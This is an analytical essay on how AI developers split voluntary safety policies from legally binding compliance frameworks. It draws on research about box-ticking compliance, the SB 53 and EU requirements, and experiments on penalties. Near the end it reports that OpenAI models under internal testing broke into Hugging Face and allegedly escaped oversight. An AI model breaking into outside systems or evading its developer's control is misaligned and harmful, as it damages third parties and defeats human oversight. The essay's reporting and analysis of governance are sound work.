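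Some employers had signed agreements with a federal enforcement office that set goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. Research by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which Krieger and colleagues summarise, found that these agreements increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little, and may have harmed some minority groups. The main difference is that the agreements committed employers to a result and someone outside the company would hold them to it, whereas an employer could run a training course every year and report success even if it promoted no more women or minorities.

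A separate ethics office may not protect ethical judgment just by existing. Waldman describes Edelman's account of how a company could hire a diversity officer and give her office no power. An AI developer could do the same with an ethics team. A regulator or judge who saw the team on the organisation chart might then give the company credit for being more careful, even though the team had not changed any release.

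### Box-ticking in technology companies

Waldman believes privacy law is developing the way employment law did. He interviewed professionals he met at privacy industry conferences, and surveyed and interviewed companies that sell compliance services. He also attended the industry's webinars, read its trade journals, and drew on a twenty-month project of interviews with privacy staff, lawyers and engineers. He found his first interviewees through personal referrals and later recruited more randomly, at engineering conferences and through mailing lists.

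The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to consider the risks that their use of data creates for individuals. The privacy staff and lawyers Waldman interviewed understood this. But one of them, a deputy general counsel in Silicon Valley, said that many of the risk programmes he had seen dealt more with risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits or having to testify before Congress. A partner at a large law firm agreed that risk programmes often ended up this way.

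The same action often reduces both the risk to users and the risk to the company. Collecting less data, for example, protects users and reduces the company's legal exposure. But some practices harm users and are unlikely to lead to a fine, and a team that has learned to think only about the company's risk has no reason to object to them. At a developer of frontier AI, these would include practices whose harms no law yet covers.

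Privacy staff at three large American technology companies told Waldman that they often used checklists, which help employees follow the rules without having to understand them all. Checklists became a problem when they were the whole review. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees had the impression that the privacy team, whose job was to audit new designs, preferred not to hold anyone up. One of them, a former Google engineer, explained that "nobody wants to stop creativity".

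Outside checks had a similar weakness. After a privacy case in 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, required Google to have an independent outsider assess its privacy programme regularly. The first report, in 2012, concluded that Google's controls were working well enough. In the redacted version Waldman read, almost all the evidence for this was Google's own statements. He distinguishes an audit, in which the auditor examines the evidence and reaches their own conclusion, from an assessment, which starts from what management asserts. Six AI developers have agreed to hire outside auditors, who could end up doing either, whatever their contracts call the work.

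Waldman's interviews are good evidence that box-ticking happens, but they do not show how common it is. The most vivid remarks come from a few former employees. An engineer who sees only the final approval may not know what the lawyers and privacy staff argued about beforehand. Waldman also says that many companies take their privacy structures seriously and that many privacy professionals work hard for consumers.

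Waldman did more fieldwork for his later book, *Industry Unbound*, which draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation. According to a review in Jotwell, he set out to explain why companies with well-meaning and well-trained privacy staff still produce bad results for privacy. He found that the companies limit these employees' influence and redirect their work to serve data collection. If he is right, hiring more ethical people into a compliance office will not help much unless the company also gives them the authority to refuse.

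### Officers who treated the law as a minimum

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same profession. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders, nine in all and all at multinational companies, according to Waldman's summary. These officers saw legal rules as a minimum. Several of the Americans described themselves as stewards of data, with responsibilities to the consumers it came from, and some said their main aim was to keep the trust of customers, employees and society. Their job combined compliance review with ethical judgment, and they considered ethical judgment the larger part.

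The law privacy officers worked under was very open-ended. The FTC had become the main American privacy regulator by using its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that the agency, privacy advocates, market and media pressure, and the growth of the privacy profession together shifted attention from procedures such as notice and consent to whether companies were violating consumers' expectations. Those expectations change as technology does, so a privacy officer could not ensure compliance by completing a form once. Someone had to anticipate which new uses of data customers would see as a betrayal, ideally before a regulator or newspaper identified them.

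The FTC sometimes found that formal disclosure was not enough. In 2009 it concluded that Sears, which had relied on a long, legalistic licence agreement, had not adequately told customers how much of their behaviour its software would monitor. A company that had treated disclosure as a formality would have learned from this case that it had to do more.

State attorneys general, who enforce state privacy laws, sometimes got companies to do more than the law explicitly required. Danielle Citron, whose research Waldman also describes, found that California's attorney general brought technology companies together in working groups and persuaded them to adopt new practices on mobile privacy and on intimate images shared without consent. Officials and companies were working out what decent practice would be, much as Heimer and Gazley saw clinic staff and monitors do. Here too, the regulated companies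 helped shape the standard, but an official with the public's interests in mind also took part.

Vague law also has defenders among legal scholars. Margot Kaminski argues that broad terms in the GDPR become clear when companies read them alongside the official guidance, and that the system is meant to work this way. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog think lawyers can work out what counts as adequate notice from the FTC's past settlements. In TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview*, Solove, who helps run a conference for privacy professionals, praises many of Waldman's criticisms but maintains that many privacy laws and corporate privacy programmes are generally good.

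Waldman grants that even the focus on company risk has advantages. A possible fine of 4 per cent of global revenue makes executives listen. A privacy officer who gets into the meeting by talking about fines can then raise other concerns, a chance an ethicist with no statute to cite might never get.

Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed nine admired executives about their own work, so the picture is probably flattering. A less admired officer might have talked mostly about fines. The interviews show that a senior person can combine the two jobs and take both seriously, but not that most do or that the products were better as a result.

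### Why the findings differ

"Equal employment opportunity" and "unfair" practices are both open to wide interpretation, yet the first allowed employers to comply only in appearance, while the second seems to have pushed some privacy officers to think harder. Vague law alone cannot explain this difference. Waldman partly blames the combination of vague aims and specific procedures. A company that does not know what the law requires, but knows that a written policy will count in its favour, will write the policy.

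By this reasoning, privacy officers should have had less reason to exercise judgment as the law offered them more procedures. The GDPR requires records of data processing and, for risky uses, an impact assessment that can help protect the company from liability. But the GDPR cannot explain all of Waldman's findings. The former Google employee spoke to him in 2016, two years before the regulation took effect. Google had been under its FTC order since 2011, so any legal pressure towards box-ticking would have come from the supposedly flexible American system.

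Seniority explains more of the difference, because Bamberger and Mulligan talked to people at the top of the privacy profession, while much of Waldman's evidence on box-ticking came from engineers. In earlier research comparing the two groups, Waldman found that chief privacy officers tended to think about privacy as trust. Many engineers thought about it as a matter of which choices to offer users, made decisions case by case, and often put speed and efficiency first. Both accounts could therefore be true of the same company, where an executive talks sincerely about stewardship while a junior product team waits for somebody to tick the boxes. In *Privacy Law in Practice*, Gulati-Gilbert similarly finds reasons for optimism and alarm in the existing research, because the profession is growing and knowledgeable but organisational dynamics hold it back.

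At an AI developer, a junior reviewer can say whether a safety report has all its sections, but it usually takes someone with access to the chief executive to say that a model should not be released even though its report is complete. A thoughtful head of compliance will make little difference if the staff who review each model have only a template to work from.

How active the regulator is also matters, though the number of cases it brings may be a poor measure of this. By its own count, the FTC has brought only about ten privacy cases a year, but lawyers study its settlements closely because each one may change the advice they have to give. What the regulator accepts as proof of compliance seems more important. The FTC rejected Sears's licence agreement, but its order against Google allowed an assessment that consisted largely of Google's assurances. The same agency could therefore encourage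 companies to use judgment in one case and to produce paperwork in the next.

Companies may have a reason to care about the purpose of a rule when the person checking them can reject a procedure that fails to serve it. This explanation fits the cases from employment and privacy law as well as Babb's account of audits. The court that examined the nepotism rule could reject such a procedure, as could the officials who enforced hiring goals. The judge who thought any reasonable policy was enough gave up that power. This is an inference from several fields, and none of the researchers designed a study to test it.

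Judging companies by outcomes would also be harder in frontier AI. An official can count how many women a company has promoted, but should not wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a developer's precautions work. The regulator would have to judge the precautions themselves, for instance by asking whether a test could have detected the danger it was meant to detect. Edelman and her colleagues found that judges were most deferential when they had to rule on something they could not observe. A regulator with few technical staff would be in a similar position when a developer presented a long and impressive evaluation report.

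### When companies' practices come before the law

Edelman's six stages begin with a statute, although she notes that lobbying helps make statutes vague. Lawmakers can also write companies' existing procedures into the law from the start. Waldman, in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, counted more than fifty proposals for comprehensive privacy legislation in the United States over three years. Most were roughly alike, combining a set of individual rights with internal compliance by the companies. When a legislature writes such procedures into law, they become legal requirements without a judge first having to mistake them for the law's goal.

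Frontier AI law developed in this order, building on developers' own safety frameworks. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies' technical work can influence regulation as lobbying does. One of their examples is evaluations, the tests developers run to find out what a model can do and how dangerous it is. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, Anthropic wrote that the newness of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should direct its efforts towards helping evaluation practices mature. Yew and Judge think such arguments draw regulators towards voluntary commitments and present the industry as the technical authority.

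Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless or that the companies are insincere. Even if Anthropic was entirely right that the science was too young for detailed rules, the effect on the law would be the same. The people who know best how to test a model mostly work for the companies that sell it, so a regulator will probably ask them what an adequate test looks like. Yew and Judge show how this influence can work. It is harder to show that it changed a particular law.

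Legal endogeneity is an argument against the simplest way to separate compliance review from ethical judgment, which is to move everyone who cares about the law's purpose into a separate ethics team. The staff who interpret a vague AI law will decide part of what it requires, and other developers, and eventually regulators, may copy them. This split would leave that interpretation to people whose main task is to protect the company.

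## How AI developers split their safety policies from their legal documents

OpenAI's lawyers already have some of this interpretive power. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has both a voluntary safety policy and a compliance framework, and its legal team decides which updates the compliance framework needs. The split affects which promises a regulator can enforce and who inside the company can change them.

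### From voluntary promises to law

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, had proposed this kind of policy, in which a company names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and says what safeguards it will have ready when a model reaches them. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not prepare the safeguards in time.

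At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frontier AI safety policies, and four more joined later. The agreement had no legal force. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies, of which nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

Governments then made parts of this practice compulsory. The European Union expected signatories to follow its Code of Practice from August 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Companies still write their own plans under both, but must now follow them.

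### What California requires

California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, these developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*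 (2025) adds that a developer must publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others.

The scope of most of these duties depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

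Legislators changed the threshold while drafting the bill. An earlier version set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited misleading statement can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The state's attorney general enforces the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents.

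### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act is the binding European law, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it. The Act's safety duties apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office exempts them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

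The Act defines systemic risk more loosely than California defines catastrophic risk, and sets no minimum number of deaths. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact because of a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Signatories have to identify such risks, test for them and keep them at an acceptable level. For each new frontier model, they should normally bring in independent evaluators, with at least twenty business days of access recommended before release. They commit to keeping their risk management staff independent. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten. The European Commission has enforcement powers from August 2026, and Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide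 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Laws that make companies write the rules

Management-based regulation requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan for managing them and carry it out. Food safety law often works this way. A factory identifies where contamination could enter its production line and writes down its controls, and inspectors check both the plan and whether the factory follows it. Alternatively, a government can regulate a danger by prescribing equipment, such as seat belts, or by setting a required result, such as a maximum level of pollution.

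This approach suits dangers that companies understand better than officials do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 in similar terms. The law relies on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues hope this evidence will help lawmakers write better rules later.

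Europe goes furthest in letting companies decide how much risk to accept while making them explain the decision. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a signatory to set its own measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies. How much risk to impose on strangers is an ethical judgment, so a company has to make one to write this compliance document.

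Management-based regulation also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a developer commits to ten specific safeguards, it can be held to each one, but a breach of a single commitment to "appropriate" safeguards would be hard to prove. Unlike the employers who gradually shaped civil rights law, frontier AI developers write the enforceable text themselves, and their lawyers know that each specific sentence could create legal liability.

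### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's voluntary policy is more ambitious than its legal document in some ways and narrower in others. Anthropic explains in the policy's first footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". The footnote dates from version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did.

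The capability thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's summary, its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. So when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill in cybersecurity, it was responding to a danger covered by the legal document but not by the policy's thresholds.

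Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, runs the company's voluntary policy and decides how to interpret it. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. No statute requires Anthropic to keep the policy's promises. The company relies instead on its board, internal reports of non-compliance and a roughly annual outside review that covers only procedure.

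SB 53 governs Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Until then, it must follow the current version or risk a penalty.

The law still covers the voluntary policy in part, because SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic could break the law by lying in the policy about how it manages such risks, but it would not do so by openly changing its approach.

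### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific regulatory obligations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework* overlap heavily. In the *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical threats if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines "Tier 2" in almost the same words, and the old "Critical" level has become "Tier 3". This overlap is reassuring in one respect, since the safety staff do not have to test every model against two unrelated scales.

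But the two documents cover different risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of tracked capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The governance framework also covers nuclear and radiological threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework and dropped it from the second, so the legal document now covers a risk that the voluntary one no longer does. Its treatment of manipulation is thin, however. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", describes no tiers for manipulation, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

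The voluntary document is stricter about models still in development. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The governance framework has no equally explicit rule. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

Different people also control the two documents. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee can reverse them. The heads of safety teams, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, among others, can propose updates to the governance framework. The legal function oversees the process and decides which updates will keep the framework "state-of-the-art and adequate for its purpose". The board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish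 subsidiary see material changes "for oversight".

Lawyers are well placed to notice when a statute changes, but whether a safeguard is still state of the art is mostly a technical question. OpenAI says its lawyers will work with other staff, but a safety researcher who wants a stronger promise in the enforceable document still has to get it through a process run by the lawyers, who also defend the company when it breaks such promises.

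### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Its governance mixes legal and ethical review more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes an earlier version, under which "appropriate" bodies approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. That version lists two safety councils "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of such bodies.

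That wording would let a compliance council approve a plan alone, or let all three bodies examine it together. Only the AGI Safety Council is also assigned to review how staff carry out the plan. SB 53 holds Google to the promises in whichever document it publishes as its frontier AI framework.

### A hundred deaths, one at a time

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and each year kills one in ten million of them, perhaps through bad advice about combining medicines. Those 100 deaths a year would happen in different homes on different days, so no single incident would kill more than 50 people.

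| Law or document | Does the harm count? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No single incident is large enough, and bad medical advice is not on the list of causes |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Probably not | It covers weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Probably not | The definition is open-ended, but none of the four risk categories fits |
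| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No | It concerns existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly | Systemic risk has no minimum number of deaths, and a model's reach matters |

Even if the chatbot killed one user in ten thousand, or 100,000 people a year, it would not pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines the term. The statute lists what the model must be doing in the "single incident" that causes the harm, and giving bad medical advice is not on the list. A lawyer might argue that "single incident" limits only the property damage, so that separate deaths could be added together, but the same phrase introduces the list, which surely applies to deaths too.

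OpenAI's definition of severe harm is more flexible. It "includes" incidents with more than 50 deaths but is not limited to them, so OpenAI's staff could treat 100 scattered deaths as severe harm without contradicting the document. They would then have to add a category for such harm, though the existing category of harmful manipulation might be enough if the chatbot had manipulated its users into harming themselves.

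In Europe, the company could argue that the risk does not come from advanced capabilities, because older models and ordinary websites also give bad medical advice. If it knew that its model had caused a death, though, it might have to report that death within ten days. This would be difficult to know, because tens of thousands of people in a population of ten million die every year, and nobody would notice one more death without looking for it.

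None of this determines whether the deaths are acceptable. The same chatbot might save thousands of people by telling them to see a doctor, and bereaved families could still sue under ordinary law. Someone has to compare the benefits with the deaths and decide whether a safer version is worth making. Anthropic notes that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts address concerns outside the voluntary policy. But a company could follow all four documents without anyone making that comparison.

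### Protecting judgment or protecting the company

Anthropic's footnote best illustrates the case for keeping two documents. If the voluntary policy had to use California's definition, the people who write it would spend their time on incidents with as few as 51 casualties, and lawyers would check each sentence for wording that could lead to a penalty. Separate documents let safety staff use the concepts they find useful and revise them when they turn out to be wrong.

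Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes look like honest attempts to work through problems in public. In July, it clarified its threshold for automated research after internal discussion of an awkward case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow progress enough to keep its overall pace constant. Another revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

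One objection to the split is that it puts ambitious promises where a company can drop them. Version 3.0 offers some support for this. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now presents its most ambitious measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

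That may be a good argument, and Anthropic made it openly. SB 53, which the company had praised for preventing developers from quietly weakening their commitments, would not have stopped this change even if the old promise had been in the compliance framework. The law lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. It does add a penalty for breaking a promise before withdrawing it.

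The complaint that Anthropic missed its own deadline over Mythos Preview shows how much it can matter which document contains a rule. Version 3.0 of the company's voluntary policy gave it 30 days to publish a risk analysis after finding that an internal model posed significant new risks, including from chemical and biological weapons. The alleged breach drew a critical post, but it could have led to a penalty if the deadline had been in the compliance framework instead. Anthropic narrowed the rule in May, and for internal models it now covers only misalignment and automated research. This change may or may not be connected to the post.

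### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The clearest dispute so far about a developer's duty to follow its own framework began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

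Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The group pointed out that the Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models at this level, to guard against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

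OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. Its tests and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

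Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

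OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it interpreted its own rule when the rule would have been inconvenient, which is the harder problem. SB 53 made that a possible legal violation, whereas previously it would have been a matter for critics.

Less than four months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under the California law. It omits the disputed rule, and OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" mitigations in proportion to the risk. Anyone who made the same complaint today would first have to show that a promise in the Preparedness Framework still binds the company. The complaint would be weaker than it was in February, but not hopeless, because OpenAI says that the two documents "together" describe its practices.

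The timing does not prove that OpenAI wanted to escape the rule, since the company also had European obligations to meet and a single document for both laws is convenient. Whatever the motive, the effect is the one that critics of the split predict.

### What the voluntary framework still did

Events in the summer of 2026 are better evidence for keeping a voluntary document. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The company later asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models in training or evaluation.

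The Preparedness Framework, which no regulator had asked for, already applied to models in development. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, both argued that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. In August, OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company paused work on Astra and made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20 per cent more computing power. The framework contributed to this response, which no frontier AI law required.

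In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The new version could be stricter or looser, and because the document is voluntary, the choice is largely OpenAI's.

A voluntary promise can still lead to a lawsuit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. If the state wins, developers will learn that moving a promise out of the compliance framework does not remove all the legal risk of making it.

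### Can a law require people to look for new risks?

To comply with the EU Code, signatories must look for systemic risks beyond those the Code specifies. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarises Measure 2.1, they assess the specified risks and also follow a structured process to compile their own list, considering the nature of each risk and where it might come from. This contradicts what advocates of separation often assume, which is that compliance staff work through a fixed list and only an ethics team will look beyond it.

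This is a serious argument against separation. Unlike a voluntary ethics team's work, the search for unfamiliar dangers then has a budget and a deadline, and an executive who wants to skip it has to explain why to a regulator.

The search is limited to systemic risks, and the company's own staff decide what qualifies. The Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the same four categories, after what the company describes as a holistic process drawing on its own research and outside experts.

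The overlap between OpenAI's list and the Code's could have innocent explanations. The officials and experts who drafted the Code may have chosen the right risks, and OpenAI describes its document as a public summary, so its full framework may contain more. But a company that searched hard for other risks and found none would publish the same list as a company that copied the Code. To distinguish between them, a regulator would need to see which other risks the staff considered and why they rejected them.

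## What rules and penalties do to individual judgment

The European Code can require a company to search for unfamiliar risks, but it cannot control how hard the staff think when searching. Advocates of separation worry that attaching a penalty to a rule changes the question people ask, from whether an action is right to whether breaking the rule is worth the penalty. Psychologists call the way a person classifies a choice a decision frame. In an ethical frame, people think about what they owe to others, and in a business frame they compare costs and benefits. If penalties push reviewers into the business frame, compliance work could weaken their judgment about risks that no rule covers.

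### Weak penalties

In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) tested this idea in three studies of dilemmas where people could cooperate or look after themselves. In the first two, participants cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. The second study suggested that this happened because penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

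In this theory, a penalty can lead people to see a decision as a business matter rather than an ethical one. They then weigh the penalty against the gain. A large fine can still secure compliance because it outweighs the gain. A small fine removes the ethical motive without providing enough of a financial one, so the theory predicts the worst results from small fines.

Experiments with investment games found a similar pattern. One player sends money to another and asks for some of it back. With no threat of a penalty, the second player typically returned something, though less than requested. Under the threat of a severe penalty, most returned the full amount requested, but under the threat of a weak one, the most common choice was to return nothing. The results were the same whether the first player chose to make the threat or chance imposed it, so resentment at being threatened cannot explain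 them.

Tenbrunsel has also written about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing everyone on board. Engineers had recommended a delay the night before, but managers at the contractor went ahead after being asked to make a "management decision". In the same passage, quoted in The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011), she reports that more than 94 per cent of people who saw a decision through an ethical frame behaved ethically, compared with about 44 per cent of those who saw it through a business frame. The gap is large, but people who were going to behave well anyway may also have been more likely to see the decision as an ethical one.

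Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2022), in *It's Just Business*, tested whether a business frame itself causes people to misrepresent facts, and found that it does. The frame changed how much people weighed costs and benefits, how much they cared about others and how abstractly they thought. The researchers could make misrepresentation more or less common by changing these ways of thinking. This is mildly encouraging for companies that combine compliance review with ethical judgment, because a compliance form that makes reviewers describe who could get hurt might counteract the business frame. But the experiments tested honesty, and an honest reviewer can still miss a danger.

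### Doing the minimum

The penalty experiments mostly measure whether people break a rule. For AI developers, it matters more whether people who obey the rule go beyond what it requires. Sooy (2016) measured this separately in *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*.

Sooy recruited 480 people online, most of whom had experience supervising others. Some played the manager of a factory that emits a toxic gas, in a scenario adapted from Tenbrunsel and Messick. Regulations required them to run expensive pollution control equipment at least 80 per cent of the time. The others played a financial underwriter who had to decide how clearly to disclose bad news about a share offering. Everyone faced a possible fine, which was too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule for some participants and more than large enough for others.

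| | Weak fines | Strong fines |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the choice as ethical | 43.6% | 35.6% |
| Broke the rule | 8.4% | 3.9% |
| Did the legal minimum | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Did more than the minimum | 39.6% | 40.4% |

Strong fines more than halved the number of violations but hardly changed how many people did more than the law required. In the factory scenario, 152 of the 251 participants ran the equipment for exactly 80 per cent of the time. Without the rule, they might have run it less, or not at all. Since every participant faced both a rule and a penalty, the experiment cannot show whether the rule discouraged anyone from doing more. Participants also received one dollar whatever they chose, so doing the right thing did not reduce their pay.

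Sooy also varied whether the offender would have to admit fault in a settlement. American financial regulators usually let companies pay without admitting anything, which critics say turns fines into a cost of business. When the settlement included an admission, 44.3 per cent of participants saw their choice as ethical, compared with 35.2 per cent without one. The effect came from cases where the manager, rather than the firm, would be at fault.

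A later experiment by Sooy, with 230 students, complicates this. According to Ivey Business School's *How the Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, an admission of fault improved compliance when fines were weak but worsened it when they were strong. Students playing investors had predicted the opposite. If the finding holds for companies, California might make its fairly small fines under SB 53 more effective by requiring developers to admit violations. But two experiments with conflicting details are not much to base a policy on.

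### The day-care fines

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) is the most famous study of a penalty that backfired. It took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, while a babysitter would have cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

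Before the fine, these centres averaged 8 late arrivals per centre per week. The average rose to about 16 during the twelve weeks of the fine and about 19 in the four weeks after the researchers removed it. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9 to 8 over the same three periods.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations for why more parents collected their children late from daycare after a fine was introduced, but their data could not distinguish between them. The first is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness that they should not abuse, and came to see it as a service they could buy. The second is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, and they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine showed them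 that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. This second explanation needs no change in anyone's morals, so the study does not prove that money drives out morality, although people often cite it as proof.

If penalties change norms, it could help AI developers to have some reviewers whose job has nothing to do with penalties, because they would keep asking whether a decision is ethical. If penalties mainly reveal how little a company has to fear, separate reviewers would not help much, since executives would still know how little they risk by ignoring them. A better remedy would be to keep more serious consequences possible. California's lawsuit against OpenAI under public nuisance law may do this, because it shows developers that they could face worse than the maximum fine in SB 53.

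### Attempts to repeat the result

A French town got the opposite result when it introduced fines for late pick-ups at its after-school centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) compared late pick-ups in the first five months of that year with the same months of 2012. At the 11 centres with full records, the total fell from 271 to 157, or 42 per cent. Late pick-ups rose at three centres, all of which had reported few the year before.

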